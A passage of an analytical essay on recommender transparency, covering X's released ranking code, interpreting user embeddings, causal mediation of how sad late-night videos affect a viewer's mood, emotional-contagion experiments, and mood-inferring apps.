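Readers immediately claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. They had divided the weights correctly but overlooked that each weight multiplies a predicted probability. X added a note the next day explaining that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If the model gives a post a 5% chance of a like and a 0.004% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.009. The confusion is a good example of opacity through lack of technical knowledge, since the figures were public and people still misinterpreted them.

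Specialists can make mistakes too. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings in the 2025 release that were used only by abandoned code from 2023. One of them exempted posts by verified authors from a check on whether anyone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author. A reader who didn't check which parts of the code still run would have accused X of something the released pipeline no longer does.

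Much is still missing from the August code. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code and so a weak source, lists the live trained weights of Phoenix, the instructions given to the language model that classifies posts, the advertising auction, and the code that builds a user's action history. Several severity cut-offs appear only as the placeholder 9.99. "Weight" has two meanings here. X published the few dozen weights that people set to combine the predictions, but not the far more numerous weights inside Phoenix that produce those predictions.

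Bekavac and Mayer's audit covers the 2025 code and not the rewrite, but their method suits both. They start from the finished feed, trace each decision back to its source, and record every point where the released material doesn't let them go further. They found 13 such points in the 2025 code. They also grade each component by how far an outsider can inspect it, from "fully inspectable", where both the logic and the numbers are public, to "opaque", where only a name appears. In between are components whose logic is public but whose settings are not, and components that the code merely calls. On this scale, the August release made the scoring formula close to fully inspectable but left the model that feeds it about as hard to inspect as before.

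Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Taking the three questions to the code

Suppose the woman had spent her night on X, watching much the same videos, and a friend who can program had read the August release for her.

Her friend can say most about the objective. The formula lists the reactions that X wants more of and those it wants to avoid, with a weight for each. Some values vary between experimental groups, so her feed may have followed slightly different rules. Her friend cannot work out which reaction put a particular video in her feed, because that requires the live model's predictions for her. The small model from May would give predictions, but not the ones X used.

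The evidence listed in X's guide includes the friend's past engagement, the accounts and topics she follows, her IP address and the posts she has already received. The guide doesn't explain what the system concluded from this evidence, which Brown's twelve-second stop showed to be the more important half of the question. Code can still reveal an inference that users didn't know about. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found a label for each post's political leaning and an option, off by default, to log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. A comment in the code describes the label as for measurement only, and nothing in the release used it for ranking.

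The friend learns almost nothing about the channel through which a recommendation acts on her. The code separates posts by accounts she follows from posts by strangers, but this only shows where the posts were retrieved from. Phoenix predicts whether she will linger on a video, but the prediction doesn't distinguish lingering out of interest from lingering because she feels low.

X did build a tool for individuals alongside the August release. Its "Under the Hood" page lets some users download a summary of labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, it is for people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. Social Media Today quotes X's aim of letting people find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach". The tool is therefore no help to the woman, who posted nothing.

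### Reading the embeddings

If the conclusions about her lie in an embedding, someone would have to translate it. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, offer a way to do this without altering the recommender. The team works at Amazon. They propose that an embedding u is roughly a sum of a few "behavioural modes", such as dog lover or new parent:

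u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Each d is a direction shared by all users, and each w is how strongly this user shows that mode. Most of the w's are zero. For example, the woman's embedding might be 0.6 of "slow, sad videos", 0.3 of "late-night viewing" and 0.1 of "cooking". As the rotation showed, single positions in an embedding have no meaning, but directions can have meaning because they rotate with everything else.

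A sparse autoencoder finds the directions. It is a small neural network trained to rewrite each embedding as a list of mode strengths and then rebuild the embedding from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which favours using few modes for each embedding. A language model then names each mode by comparing the histories of users who score high on it with those of users who don't.

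The first test of the method used data with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote purchase histories for 100,000 invented shoppers, each with two to six of 75 modes. A transformer recommender turned those histories into embeddings, in which the autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 true ones. It was less accurate at estimating how much of each mode a given shopper had. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, its estimates averaged 0.58, while the best score any linear method could reach was 0.78.

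Nobody knows the true modes in real data, so Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the named modes could identify groups of people. They used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American shoppers, some of whom had reported in a survey that they had become parents or moved house. Users whom the method ranked highest for these events were 5.3 times as likely as the average user to have reported them. Across the whole ranking, the method placed a person who had reported the event above one who hadn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On film ratings from 6,040 people, a simpler clustering method ranked users about as well, but it missed more of the people it should have found and often gave several names to the same taste.

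These results are good for a marketer but much weaker grounds for telling one person what a system has inferred about her. When the method fails to identify a new parent, the embedding may contain no information about the baby, or the translation may have missed it. A user who wants to dispute an inference needs to know which. Critics have also found that in language models, autoencoders with a random, frozen dictionary can match fully trained ones. Kozaczuk and colleagues ran a version of this check on the synthetic data, where the random dictionary performed comparably only for small embeddings, but they did not run it on real data. They also worked with snapshots, so they have not shown that the method can track a state that changes between afternoon and 1 a.m.

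A mode is also a pattern in behaviour. The label "slow, sad videos, late at night" would give the woman something to dispute, unlike an unlabelled embedding, but the pattern could reflect either an interest in such videos or a low mood. A company could test the mode's effect by removing it from her embedding, rerunning the ranking and seeing whether the sad videos drop down the list. Kozaczuk and colleagues note that their method allows engineers to remove sensitive modes, though their experiments are about finding groups of users rather than tracing recommendations.

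The same translation makes it easier for anyone who holds the embeddings to search for new parents or for people who are miserable at night, a privacy risk that Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge. This risk is a reason to show the result to the woman and to restrict who else can run the search. A company that can run such a search can also hardly claim that its embeddings are unreadable when a user asks about her own.

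### Secrecy and the people it protects

X chose not to publish its ranking weights in January, though it had no technical reason to withhold them. It had published them in 2023 and did so again in August. Companies withhold such details to protect themselves from competitors, which trade-secret law helps them do, and because they fear that spammers and marketers will game a system they understand.

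Publishing a recommender's code creates a real risk that people will use it to game the system. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, identified this risk after the 2023 release. Bekavac and Mayer found that commentary on the 2025 code came largely from informal posts by people trying to reverse-engineer the system or get their content a wider audience. Someone who knows that a copied link counts for 40 times as much as a like has a reason to write posts that ask people to copy the link.

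A well-built system can withstand some manipulation. According to Antipov, X explains in its code that a hostile reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts only if the post reached the person through the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect. X also published part of its defence against spam. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by onyxdigital, examines the August code that decides whether a reply belongs to a coordinated campaign. Some of the cut-offs are blanked out elsewhere in the release, so outsiders can learn what kind of conduct X penalises without learning exactly how much of it they can get away with. X could measure whether spam has risen since August, which would be more useful evidence than simply citing "security reasons".

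The gaming objection is much weaker in the woman's case. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't deserve, and they exclude people who use what they learn to escape an unjustified decision. A viewer who finds out how to get fewer sad videos hasn't cheated anyone. Spammers could open accounts as viewers and pool the answers they get, which is a reason to keep the answers fairly general but not to withhold them altogether.

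Cofone and Strandburg's larger argument is that the company should not have the last word on such objections. They regard those who build and run consequential algorithms as agents of the public, to varying degrees. This creates a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf but knows more than they do and has interests of their own, like a manager who runs a firm for its shareholders. A company that objects to disclosure by citing gaming or trade secrecy may be sincere, or it may be hiding bias or carelessness, and the secrecy prevents anyone from finding out.

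One proposed test for whether companies should disclose more would have them report how often their systems err, in which direction and for which groups. These figures would help neither cheats nor competitors. Large gaps between groups, or errors mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut. That disclosure could come in stages or be limited to certain audiences. For instance, regulators might see the cut-offs while users saw only what concerned them.

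Their main examples are loan applicants and job candidates, and the test must be changed before it can apply to a feed. A video company may deny that it is the public's agent. Even if it accepts that role, a feed that accurately predicts what people will watch would have few errors and pass the test, whatever users think of that aim. The company would have to measure errors against an aim that users endorse. It could ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad to have seen what it showed them, and check whether they more often regret what they watched late at night.

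Cofone and Strandburg also think that people overstate technical opacity, since companies can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model. X's case mostly supports this. The company could give auditors the prompts for its classifiers and the trained weights of Phoenix. Even the form of the model was partly a choice, since X says that dropping hand-made features made its data pipelines and servers much simpler. A more readable design might have made worse recommendations, which would be a good reason to reject it, but X's guide doesn't compare the two.

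How a recommendation acts on users is the exception, because even access to every weight and prompt would not reveal it. To find out, someone would have to vary what people see and ask them how they feel.

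## Channel: the route by which a recommendation acts on a person

The woman first asked whether she gets sad videos because the subject interests her or because she is feeling low. A company could easily answer a different question truthfully, because "channel" can also mean the place where the software found a video or the moment she sees it.

### Three meanings of one word

Engineers sometimes call a retrieval source a channel. Telling a user that a video came through the channel for accounts she doesn't follow would be accurate and easy, but it wouldn't help her understand how the video acts on her. The source doesn't show this, since a friend's video can affect her mood and a stranger's can simply interest her.

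She is asking about the psychological or bodily route, which is also what Biswas and colleagues mean by "channel". In their diagram, a person's state acts through several channels to produce a decision, and the decision leads to an outcome that feeds back into the state.

The timing of a recommendation changes how strongly each route affects a person, but it is not itself a route. A song that has no effect on someone at lunchtime may upset her at night. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a 2025 review, distinguishes periods when people are susceptible to a change for the worse or the better from periods when they are willing to receive help. A sleepless person at 1 a.m. may be highly susceptible but not at all receptive. A company that tells a user "we sent this notification at 12:50 because you often open the app then" has explained its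 timing, but not how the video affects her once she opens the app.

### Which routes to name

Biswas and colleagues list three channels. Biology covers hormones, including stress hormones, and the body's automatic regulation. Physiology covers heart-rate variability, sleep, activity and available energy. Neuropsychology covers attention, working memory and appraisal, which is how a person evaluates what happens to her. Where they require outcomes to be attributed to channels, they add context as a fourth.

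This list suits a clinic better than a video feed. Its first two entries overlap, since heart-rate variability largely measures the automatic regulation that the paper classes as biology. The three channels are also layers of one event more than competing explanations of it. If hospital photographs upset the woman, she appraises them as sad while her heart rate and hormones change, so all three channels operate at once. Almost every answer about a feed would have to include neuropsychology, because she must see a video before it can affect her. Interest and low mood both fall under that heading, so naming it wouldn't answer her question. Context doesn't belong on the list, because the video doesn't act on her through the fact that it is 1 a.m.

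Nor could the authors' own platform report on the bodily channels. It collects no measurements of heart rate, cortisol or sleep.

Four everyday words fit a feed better, partly because each leads to a different expectation about what she would do:

| Channel | What would be going on | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | She wants to know about divorce, or likes dogs | She watches such videos at noon and in good moods too |
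| Mood | She is low, and the video matches or deepens it | She watches them when low and skips them otherwise |
| Social comparison | She measures her life against the people on screen | The man talking about his divorce holds her, and the dog doesn't |
| Habit | She swipes in bed because she always does | Different videos hardly change how long she stays |

Hasan and Bunescu (2025), in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, would like researchers to replace such everyday words with terms from psychology. They sort systems by whether they model attitudes (which are stable), emotions (brief responses to something in particular) or moods (which are diffuse and last longer). Separating emotion from mood is useful, since a video may make her cry for a minute without changing the mood she wakes up in. But the scheme leaves out habit, and everyday words are easier for her to dispute, since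 she can say "I wasn't low" more confidently than she can deny a change in appraisal.

Sleep should stay on the list, though. A feed that keeps her up until two can spoil the next day even if every video was cheerful.

Each of these channels could be divided further. For example, emotions may spread because people mimic each other's expressions, adopt each other's view of an event, or converge in bodily arousal, according to *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns*. A company need not be that specific. Its answer is detailed enough when more detail would not change what the user objects to or does next.

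### Total, direct and mediated effects

Let R be 1 when the app shows a user a sad video and 0 when it shows her a neutral one. Let M be 1 if she is in a low mood afterwards, and Y be 1 if she keeps watching. The total effect of R on Y is how much the sad video changes her chance of continuing to watch, through all routes. The direct effect is how much it would change that chance if her mood stayed as it would have been after the neutral video. The mediated effect is the part that arises because the sad video changes her mood and her mood changes whether she keeps watching.

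Write M(r) for the mood she would be in if R were r, and Y(r, m) for what she would do if R were r and her mood were m. With E for an average over many nights, the definitions are:

Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Mediated effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect. Both contain a term that nobody can observe directly, Y(1, M(0)), which is the outcome on a night when she sees the sad video but has the mood she would have had without it.

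Two invented models show how a sad video can have the same effect on viewing through different channels. In model A, the video affects viewing only through mood. A user's chance of being low is 0.8 after a sad video and 0.2 otherwise, and she keeps watching with probability 0.7 if she is low and 0.2 if she isn't. Her overall chance of watching on is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 with the sad video and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3 without it. In model B, the video doesn't change her mood, and her mood doesn't affect whether she keeps watching. She keeps watching with probability 0.6 after a sad video and 0.3 otherwise, perhaps because the subject interests her.

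Suppose the company shows sad videos to a random half of a million viewers like her and neutral ones to the rest. Both models predict that 60% of the first group and 30% of the second will keep watching. The experiment would show that sad videos keep people watching, but not why, and adding viewers would only make the two percentages more precise. The models make different predictions when something holds M at 0. In model A, she then keeps watching with probability 0.2 whichever video she sees, so the sad video has no effect, whereas in model B it still raises that probability by 0.3.

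The difference has practical consequences. If model B is right, she is a viewer with an interest in sad subjects, and a limit on such videos at night would mostly annoy her. If model A is right, the same limit might do her good. (Even model B excludes only mood. A "direct" effect is a remainder, and it could consist of interest, social comparison, habit or something else that nobody has measured.)

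Perfect data on R and Y do not make the route structurally identifiable. Even if the company knows that the whole effect runs through mood, the data do not determine the strength of each step. In model A, the sad video raises the chance of low mood by 0.6, low mood raises the chance of watching on by 0.5, and the total effect is the product, 0.3. The total would be the same if the two figures were swapped. So the company cannot learn from the viewing data how strongly sad videos depress her, which is probably the number she cares about most.

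An auditor could have the structural identifiability that Biswas and colleagues ask for, including every weight in the software, and still be unable to choose between models A and B, because the auditor doesn't know enough about the woman.

Biswas and colleagues also want a system to attribute particular outcomes to channels, which averages cannot do. Suppose the company had proved model A, and that on 100 nights with a sad video she would keep watching on about 60, but without the video she would have kept watching on only about 30. The video therefore made the difference on at least half of the 60 nights, and on more than half if it also made her stop on other nights. Nobody could say which nights those were, so an honest answer about last Tuesday would only give the probability that the video made the difference.

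### What could tell the models apart

The company could measure the mediator by asking a random sample of willing viewers how they feel after the video. If model A is right, 80% of those who saw a sad video will be low, against 20% of the others. If model B is right, the two groups will feel the same. The answers have to be accurate, and viewers have to give them after the video but before deciding whether to keep watching. Biswas and colleagues distrust what people say about the causes of their behaviour, but these viewers would report only how they feel, which is easier. Being asked might still alter a viewer's mood or interrupt their watching.

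Showing that sad videos lower mood would be only half of the proof, because the company must also show that low mood keeps people watching. Randomising the videos does not randomise mood, so insomnia, for example, could both lower a user's mood and keep her on her phone. A hidden common cause like this could in principle reproduce every figure in model A even if mood had no effect on watching, so the measurement depends on assuming that no such cause has been left out.

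Randomising the mediator removes that assumption. Nobody should try to make sleepless people miserable, but the company could distinguish the models by trying to keep people from feeling low (M = 0). It might show a comedy clip to a random half of its volunteers and then give everyone either a sad or a neutral video. If the clip kept everyone who saw it from feeling low, then under model A 20% of them would watch on after either video, while under model B 60% would watch on after the sad one and 30% after the neutral one. This test instead assumes that the clip acts only through mood, which may be false, since comedy could also use up a viewer's patience or make the sad video jarring.

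A third method relies on an instrument, something that shifts the mediator more or less at random and affects the outcome in no other way. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain. Data from millions of Facebook users showed that rainfall changed the emotional content of people's status messages and of messages by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The rain could not have affected those friends directly, but the inference still fails if it affected them in some other indirect way, such as through a cancelled visit. Rain would be a poor instrument for the woman's own mood, because it also keeps her indoors with her phone. Even a good instrument can show the effect only for people whose mood it changes.

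Biswas and colleagues propose a test of this type, a mediation analysis with an instrument for each channel, but they don't name any instruments. Their prediction also assumes that researchers observe both the state and all three channels, although the paper defines the state as hidden.

### Two experiments and what they measured

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on feeds and emotion. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, based on the user's ID. For another group, it did the same with negative posts. Positive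 words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

The outcomes were the percentages of positive and negative words in what people then posted themselves. Changes are in percentage points, and d is the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations.

| Posts left out | Positive words written | Negative words written |
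|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 (d = 0.02) | Up 0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | Up 0.06 (d = 0.008) | Down 0.07 (d = 0.02) |

The largest of these changes was one word in a thousand. People also wrote about 3% less when the feed left out positive posts and 0.3% less when it left out negative ones. These are average effects of a mild change over a single week, so they are a poor guide to what months of concentrated sad videos might do.

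Kramer and colleagues randomised R but never measured M. They conclude that friends' emotions influence "our own moods", though people might write fewer cheerful words in a gloomy feed because cheerfulness seems out of place there. They argue against simple mimicry, since leaving out negative posts also raised the number of positive words. That is a fair argument against copying, but it doesn't rule out that people chose their words out of tact.

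The experiment does provide evidence against social comparison as the main channel. If seeing friends' happiness mainly made people feel worse about their own lives, those who saw less of it should have written more cheerfully, but they wrote less cheerfully. A total effect can help distinguish between channels when they would change the outcome in opposite directions. Comparison may still have hurt some users while a larger number became happier from seeing their friends' happiness.

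A micro-randomised trial studies individual moments more closely by randomising the same person repeatedly. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the design because theories of behaviour are rarely detailed enough to specify when an app should intervene. HeartSteps, which encourages people to walk, is a standard example. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reuses its data, describes a 42-day trial with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, at times participants had chosen, the app randomised whether to send a suggestion. It sent nothing to people who were unavailable, for instance because they were already walking. The trial therefore allowed up to 37 × 42 × 5 = 7,770 randomisations.

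Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* that a walking suggestion added an average of 59 steps, or about 24%, over the next half hour. The gain was 271 steps at the start of the trial and shrank over the following weeks. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect on step count.

A video app could adopt this design by randomising whether the next video is sad each time a consenting user opens the app after midnight. The company would learn the total effect of sad videos hour by hour. To learn the route by which the videos act on her, it would still need data on her mood, and people tire of reporting their moods. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, a study of the year-long successor trial, covers ten participants, selected because they had less than 40% of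 key behavioural and psychological data missing and their answers varied enough within a day.

### Whether timing matters more than content

Biswas and colleagues predict that the timing of an intervention matters more than its content, but they are inconsistent about how much more. They treat timing as equal to content in one passage and as more important in another. They describe well-timed prompts as several times more effective than badly timed ones in one place, and as ten times or more in another. For these figures they mainly cite a 2018 paper on the design of just-in-time interventions, apps that use current data about a person to decide when and how to offer support.

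Some trials of such apps suggest that timing matters. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, a 2025 feasibility study, compared three rules for prompting people to seek support. Participants sought support 43% of the time when their need for it triggered the prompt, against 22% and 23% under the other two rules. They also rated those prompts as better timed and more helpful. The comparison was exploratory, but it varied the trigger, which most studies don't. Yang and colleagues report a study of 58 office workers in which people broke up their sitting more often after messages that took account of context than after fixed messages (53.2% against 19.9%), although the study didn't randomly assign people to groups.

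The overall evidence is weaker. Yang and colleagues reviewed 37 studies with 6,939 participants. Across four pooled trials, the average gain was 534 steps a day, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. The gains were largest where the comparison group got little or nothing. In a Dutch trial, people with the adaptive app walked 202 fewer steps a day than those with a plain step counter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller Dutch trial came closest to isolating timing, since its comparison group used a version of the app that sent reminders at random moments. There was no significant difference in running or walking between the groups.

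Research on mental health has found something similar. Von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025), in *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being*, pooled 22 trials and found a small benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. They could not say whether timing, tailoring or intensity produced it, and most of the apps in their review weren't fully adaptive. Another 2025 review, *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, found that adaptive apps reduced symptoms more than no treatment did, but not significantly more than other interventions. *Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness* (2023) reports a larger estimate of 0.77, but all the studies behind it measured people before and after, so the estimate may include changes that would have happened without the app.

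Timing probably matters, but nobody has shown that it matters more than content. HeartSteps offers a small counterexample: one kind of suggestion worked and the other, advice about sitting less, didn't, though the times for both were drawn from the same schedule. Step counts are, however, a hard test for advice about sitting less. This research also covers only apps that prompt people to make an effort. Using a feed takes no effort, so the modest results of well-meant prompts don't show that a feed can't exploit a person's bad night.

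### When the company doesn't know

The most serious objection to users' claim to be told the channel is that the owner of the feed may have nothing to disclose. A system trained to predict viewing works equally well whether model A or model B is correct. Its owner can run a successful feed for years without learning which is correct, and has no commercial need to find out.

At a minimum, the company could have a duty to disclose what it knows. This would take little effort and would give the woman some useful information, because companies that run experiments know about total effects. She could use an answer such as "Sad videos after midnight lengthen sessions like yours, and we haven't tested why." But this duty would give companies a reason not to investigate, since they would only have to disclose awkward findings if they had looked for them.

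Facebook's experience gives companies another reason to keep quiet. After the contagion study appeared, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal policy that protects research subjects. The study describes the experiment as one of the tests by which Facebook continually develops its ranking. An unpublished test would not have drawn this comment, so a company might conclude that Facebook's mistake was to publish.

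A duty to investigate would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but it would also lead to more experiments on people. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, avoided manipulating anyone by observing a random sample of Twitter users for a week, reasoning that large experiments like Facebook's have unknown consequences for those involved. Observation is gentler, but it brings back the problem of hidden common causes, only some of which their method discounts. A better compromise is to experiment on volunteers who can leave at any time, and to remove sad videos for a random half of them instead of adding any. Volunteers would be less typical of users in general, but that loss is easier to accept than another secret test.

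Platform size also limits the duty. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, the largest that Kramer and colleagues found. Only a large platform can recruit that many, though about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect as big as the one in models A and B. No company could test every channel for every topic. The duty makes sense for large platforms, and only for patterns serious enough to support a claim to know.

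The strictest option is a duty not to act on states whose effects are unknown. Read literally, it would shut down every recommender, since any choice of video may affect someone's mood in a way nobody has studied. A narrower version would forbid a company to use an estimate that someone is low, or otherwise easy to influence, to decide what she sees or when a notification goes out, until it has tested what happens to such people. A company could evade this by having no estimate with that name, so the rule should apply to what the feed does. An examiner could give the system two histories that reflect the same tastes, one from an ordinary evening and one from a sleepless night, and compare the videos it recommends.

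A platform that is not allowed to respond to low mood also can't offer a cheerful break or a helpline number. An exception for help that the user has asked for and the company has tested would solve most of this problem.

The three duties work best together. Every company should disclose what it knows and admit what it doesn't. Large platforms should investigate serious patterns, and until they have done so they should not act on the vulnerable states concerned. This puts the burden of not knowing on the company, because it can run the experiment and the woman can't. A small platform that can't afford the research could still recommend by interest.

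### What a company could do with the answer

Biswas and colleagues warn that knowledge of a person's state can be used to exploit them as well as to care for them. The figures in Model A illustrate both uses. At present, the woman keeps watching 60% of the time after a sad video. If a company learned how the video acts on her and found a way to keep her low all night, this would rise to 70%. If it used the same knowledge to keep her from ever feeling low, the figure would fall to 20%, and the company would lose two-thirds of those continued sessions.

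In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) show how the route by which a recommendation affects a person can be programmed into the recommender. They simulated 1,000 users over 30 days and inferred emotions from behaviour, counting heavy scrolling with little watching as stress. An algorithm then searched for the causes of the next day's emotions, and the recommender earned extra reward for acting on those causes when a user stayed stressed or disappointed. The reward was meant to help users recover, but reversing its sign would make the recommender seek out whatever keeps stressed people stressed.

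The evidence in this case was also weak. Time spent watching came out as a leading cause of both stress and happiness the next day. The method assumes no hidden common causes, an assumption that Jain and colleagues concede may not hold for real users. It also derived its emotion labels from the same kinds of behaviour that it then identified as causes. A company that acted on such a result could harm users while trying to help them.

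Still, a company's ignorance of its users' moods protects them less than it seems to, because its software can exploit low mood even if nobody at the company understands why. Collecting mood data adds the danger that it will be used elsewhere, for instance by an advertising team that learns which users are low and what keeps them that way. A company that asks volunteers about their mood should therefore keep their answers out of the data that train its ranking and advertising models, and give them to researchers who don't report to the teams responsible for watch time.

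## Evidence: what a system infers about a person and on what grounds

The woman's second question was what she had done to get the sad videos, and what the company took it to mean. A full answer has four parts, and she could object to each in a different way. The entries here are invented.

| What the company could show her | Example | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | One video played from 1:50 to 2:30 a.m. | "I was asleep" |
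| Inference | She was in a low mood | "I felt fine" |
| Uncertainty | The chance that she was low is 60% | "That isn't enough to act on" |
| Reason for the video | She had watched similar ones | "I watched cooking videos too, so why this?" |

TikTok gives users raw data in their viewing history and reasons in pop-up messages. For advertisements, Facebook has also shown users some of its inferences about them. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes Facebook's "ad explanations", which cover a single advertisement, from its "data explanations", which list attributes it has inferred about the user.

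### Estimating a mood from plays and skips

A music app provides a detailed example of how software can estimate a momentary state. Xu (2026), in *MeloTune*, describes an iPhone app that chooses songs for the mood it expects a listener to be in five minutes later. It represents the listener's state at time t as two numbers, each between −1 and 1:

s(t) = (v(t), a(t))

Valence, v, is how pleasant the person feels, and arousal, a, is how activated. Someone calm and content has high valence and low arousal, while someone in a panic has low valence and high arousal.

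The app can't observe either number, so it starts from the music. One model estimates the valence and arousal of the current track from its title, artist, album and editorial notes. A neural network then combines these estimates over the session in a memory of 64 numbers. When something happens after a gap of Δt, each number h moves part of the way towards a target f, which the network computes from the new event and its existing memory:

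new h = h · e^(−Δt/τ) + f · (1 − e^(−Δt/τ))

The time constant τ sets how fast the number moves. Suppose h is 0.8, f is 0.2 and τ is 10 minutes. After a gap of one minute, h falls only to 0.74, but after 30 minutes it falls to 0.23. (The network then rescales the results.)

The network uses this memory to estimate the listener's current valence and arousal and how fast each is changing, along with a confidence score. The basic forecast is the current estimate plus five minutes' worth of change. On the app's internal scale from 0 to 99, an arousal of 50 that is falling by 3 points a minute gives a forecast of 35. The app checks the forecast every five minutes and picks new songs if the target has moved by more than 15 points in either valence or arousal and the confidence score is at least 0.4.

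Skips enter the calculation separately. Xu points out that the same track can excite one listener and leave another unmoved, so the app corrects its estimate of arousal for each person:

personal arousal = track's standard arousal + c · δ

Here δ is a correction for one genre at one time of day, and c grows from 0 to 1 over the first 20 observations. Each skip, finished song or change of volume supplies a signal z, and the app updates the correction:

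new δ = 0.15 · z + 0.85 · δ

In one session, a listener gave 22 such signals for pop in the afternoon, which brought δ to −0.179 and c to 1. For this listener, a pop track with a standard arousal of 0.40 would therefore count as about 0.22.

A skip is ambiguous because the song may have been too intense or too dull, and the app can distinguish these only if the listener has set a dial to show how they feel. The corrections also apply only to arousal. The app still estimates valence from the tracks, so it infers that a listener is sad largely because the songs are sad. A feed built this way would classify the woman as unhappy whether the videos upset her or comforted her.

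The app also chooses many of the songs it uses to estimate mood, so it can confirm its own guesses. Xu found a version of this loop when two phones running the app kept changing each other's playlists. To prevent this, the app ignores the mood of songs prompted by the other phone for 60 seconds, then treats continued listening as "implicit consent", even if the listener has fallen asleep.

### Checking the estimate

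Xu trained the network on 204 sessions of their own listening. On sessions left out of training, its average error was 11.9 points for valence and 18.2 for arousal, on the scale from 0 to 99. The average arousal error exceeds the 15-point change that makes the app pick new songs, so an ordinary mistake could change the playlist. The test also doesn't measure how well the network works for other people, although every user gets the same one. Xu plans a trial with about ten listeners, including tests on people whose data the network has never seen, but has not yet reported controlled results.

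The obvious way to check the estimate is to ask people how they feel before they see it. Xu intends to do this but concedes that people also misjudge their own moods. Asking them twice within a few minutes would give some idea of the size of those mistakes. If a person's two answers typically differ by 10 points, software with an average error of 12 may be about as good as anyone could expect.

The estimate should also be more accurate than a crude guess, such as the person's usual mood at that hour, and remain so for new people and in later months. Hasan and Bunescu note that moods and emotions are hard to detect reliably in real time because they depend on context and vary considerably between users.

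A company should also check its stated uncertainty. If its software gives a 60% chance of low mood on each of many nights, people should report feeling low on about 60% of them. The c in MeloTune's formula looks like a probability but depends only on the number of observations, so twenty skips by a child who borrowed the phone would bring it to 1.

Even a truthful accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose people feel low in 100 of 1,000 late-night sessions. The software correctly flags 80 of these but also flags 180 of the other 900. It has classified 800 sessions correctly, so the company can truthfully advertise 80% accuracy. But only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31%, are right, and that is the figure the woman needs if the software has flagged her.

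Advertising profiles have the same problem. Andreou and colleagues reported that Facebook had political attributes for 179 million of 230 million American users and financial attributes for 74 million. These figures don't measure how many of the attributes were correct.

Commercial success does not show that labels are accurate. Kozaczuk and colleagues' method ranked shoppers for events such as becoming a parent, and the highest-ranked shoppers had reported these events at 5.3 times the average rate. If 2% of all shoppers were new parents, about 11% of the highest-ranked group would be. A list of that group might still be useful to a company selling prams, even though the label "new parent" would be false for about 89% of the people on it.

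### Audits of the reasons platforms display

In 2020 the European Commission asked the public whether they could find out why platforms recommended particular content to them. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (Ruohonen, 2023) reports that 583 respondents said they couldn't get enough information, and 58 said they could get some or enough. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied. Platforms have since added more explanations, but researchers have found many of them incomplete or wrong.

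*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) proposed a minimum test for Google's page of inferred interests. If browsing certain sites changes the advertisements a person sees but not the interests on the page, the page is opaque. The test can't catch every omission, since an advertising network might list one interest while using another that tends to go with it.

In a 2018 study of Facebook, Andreou and colleagues used a browser extension to collect 26,000 advertisements and their explanations from 35 people over five months. They also ran 96 successful experiments with their own advertisements, whose targeting they knew. When they targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the explanation mentioned only instant messaging.

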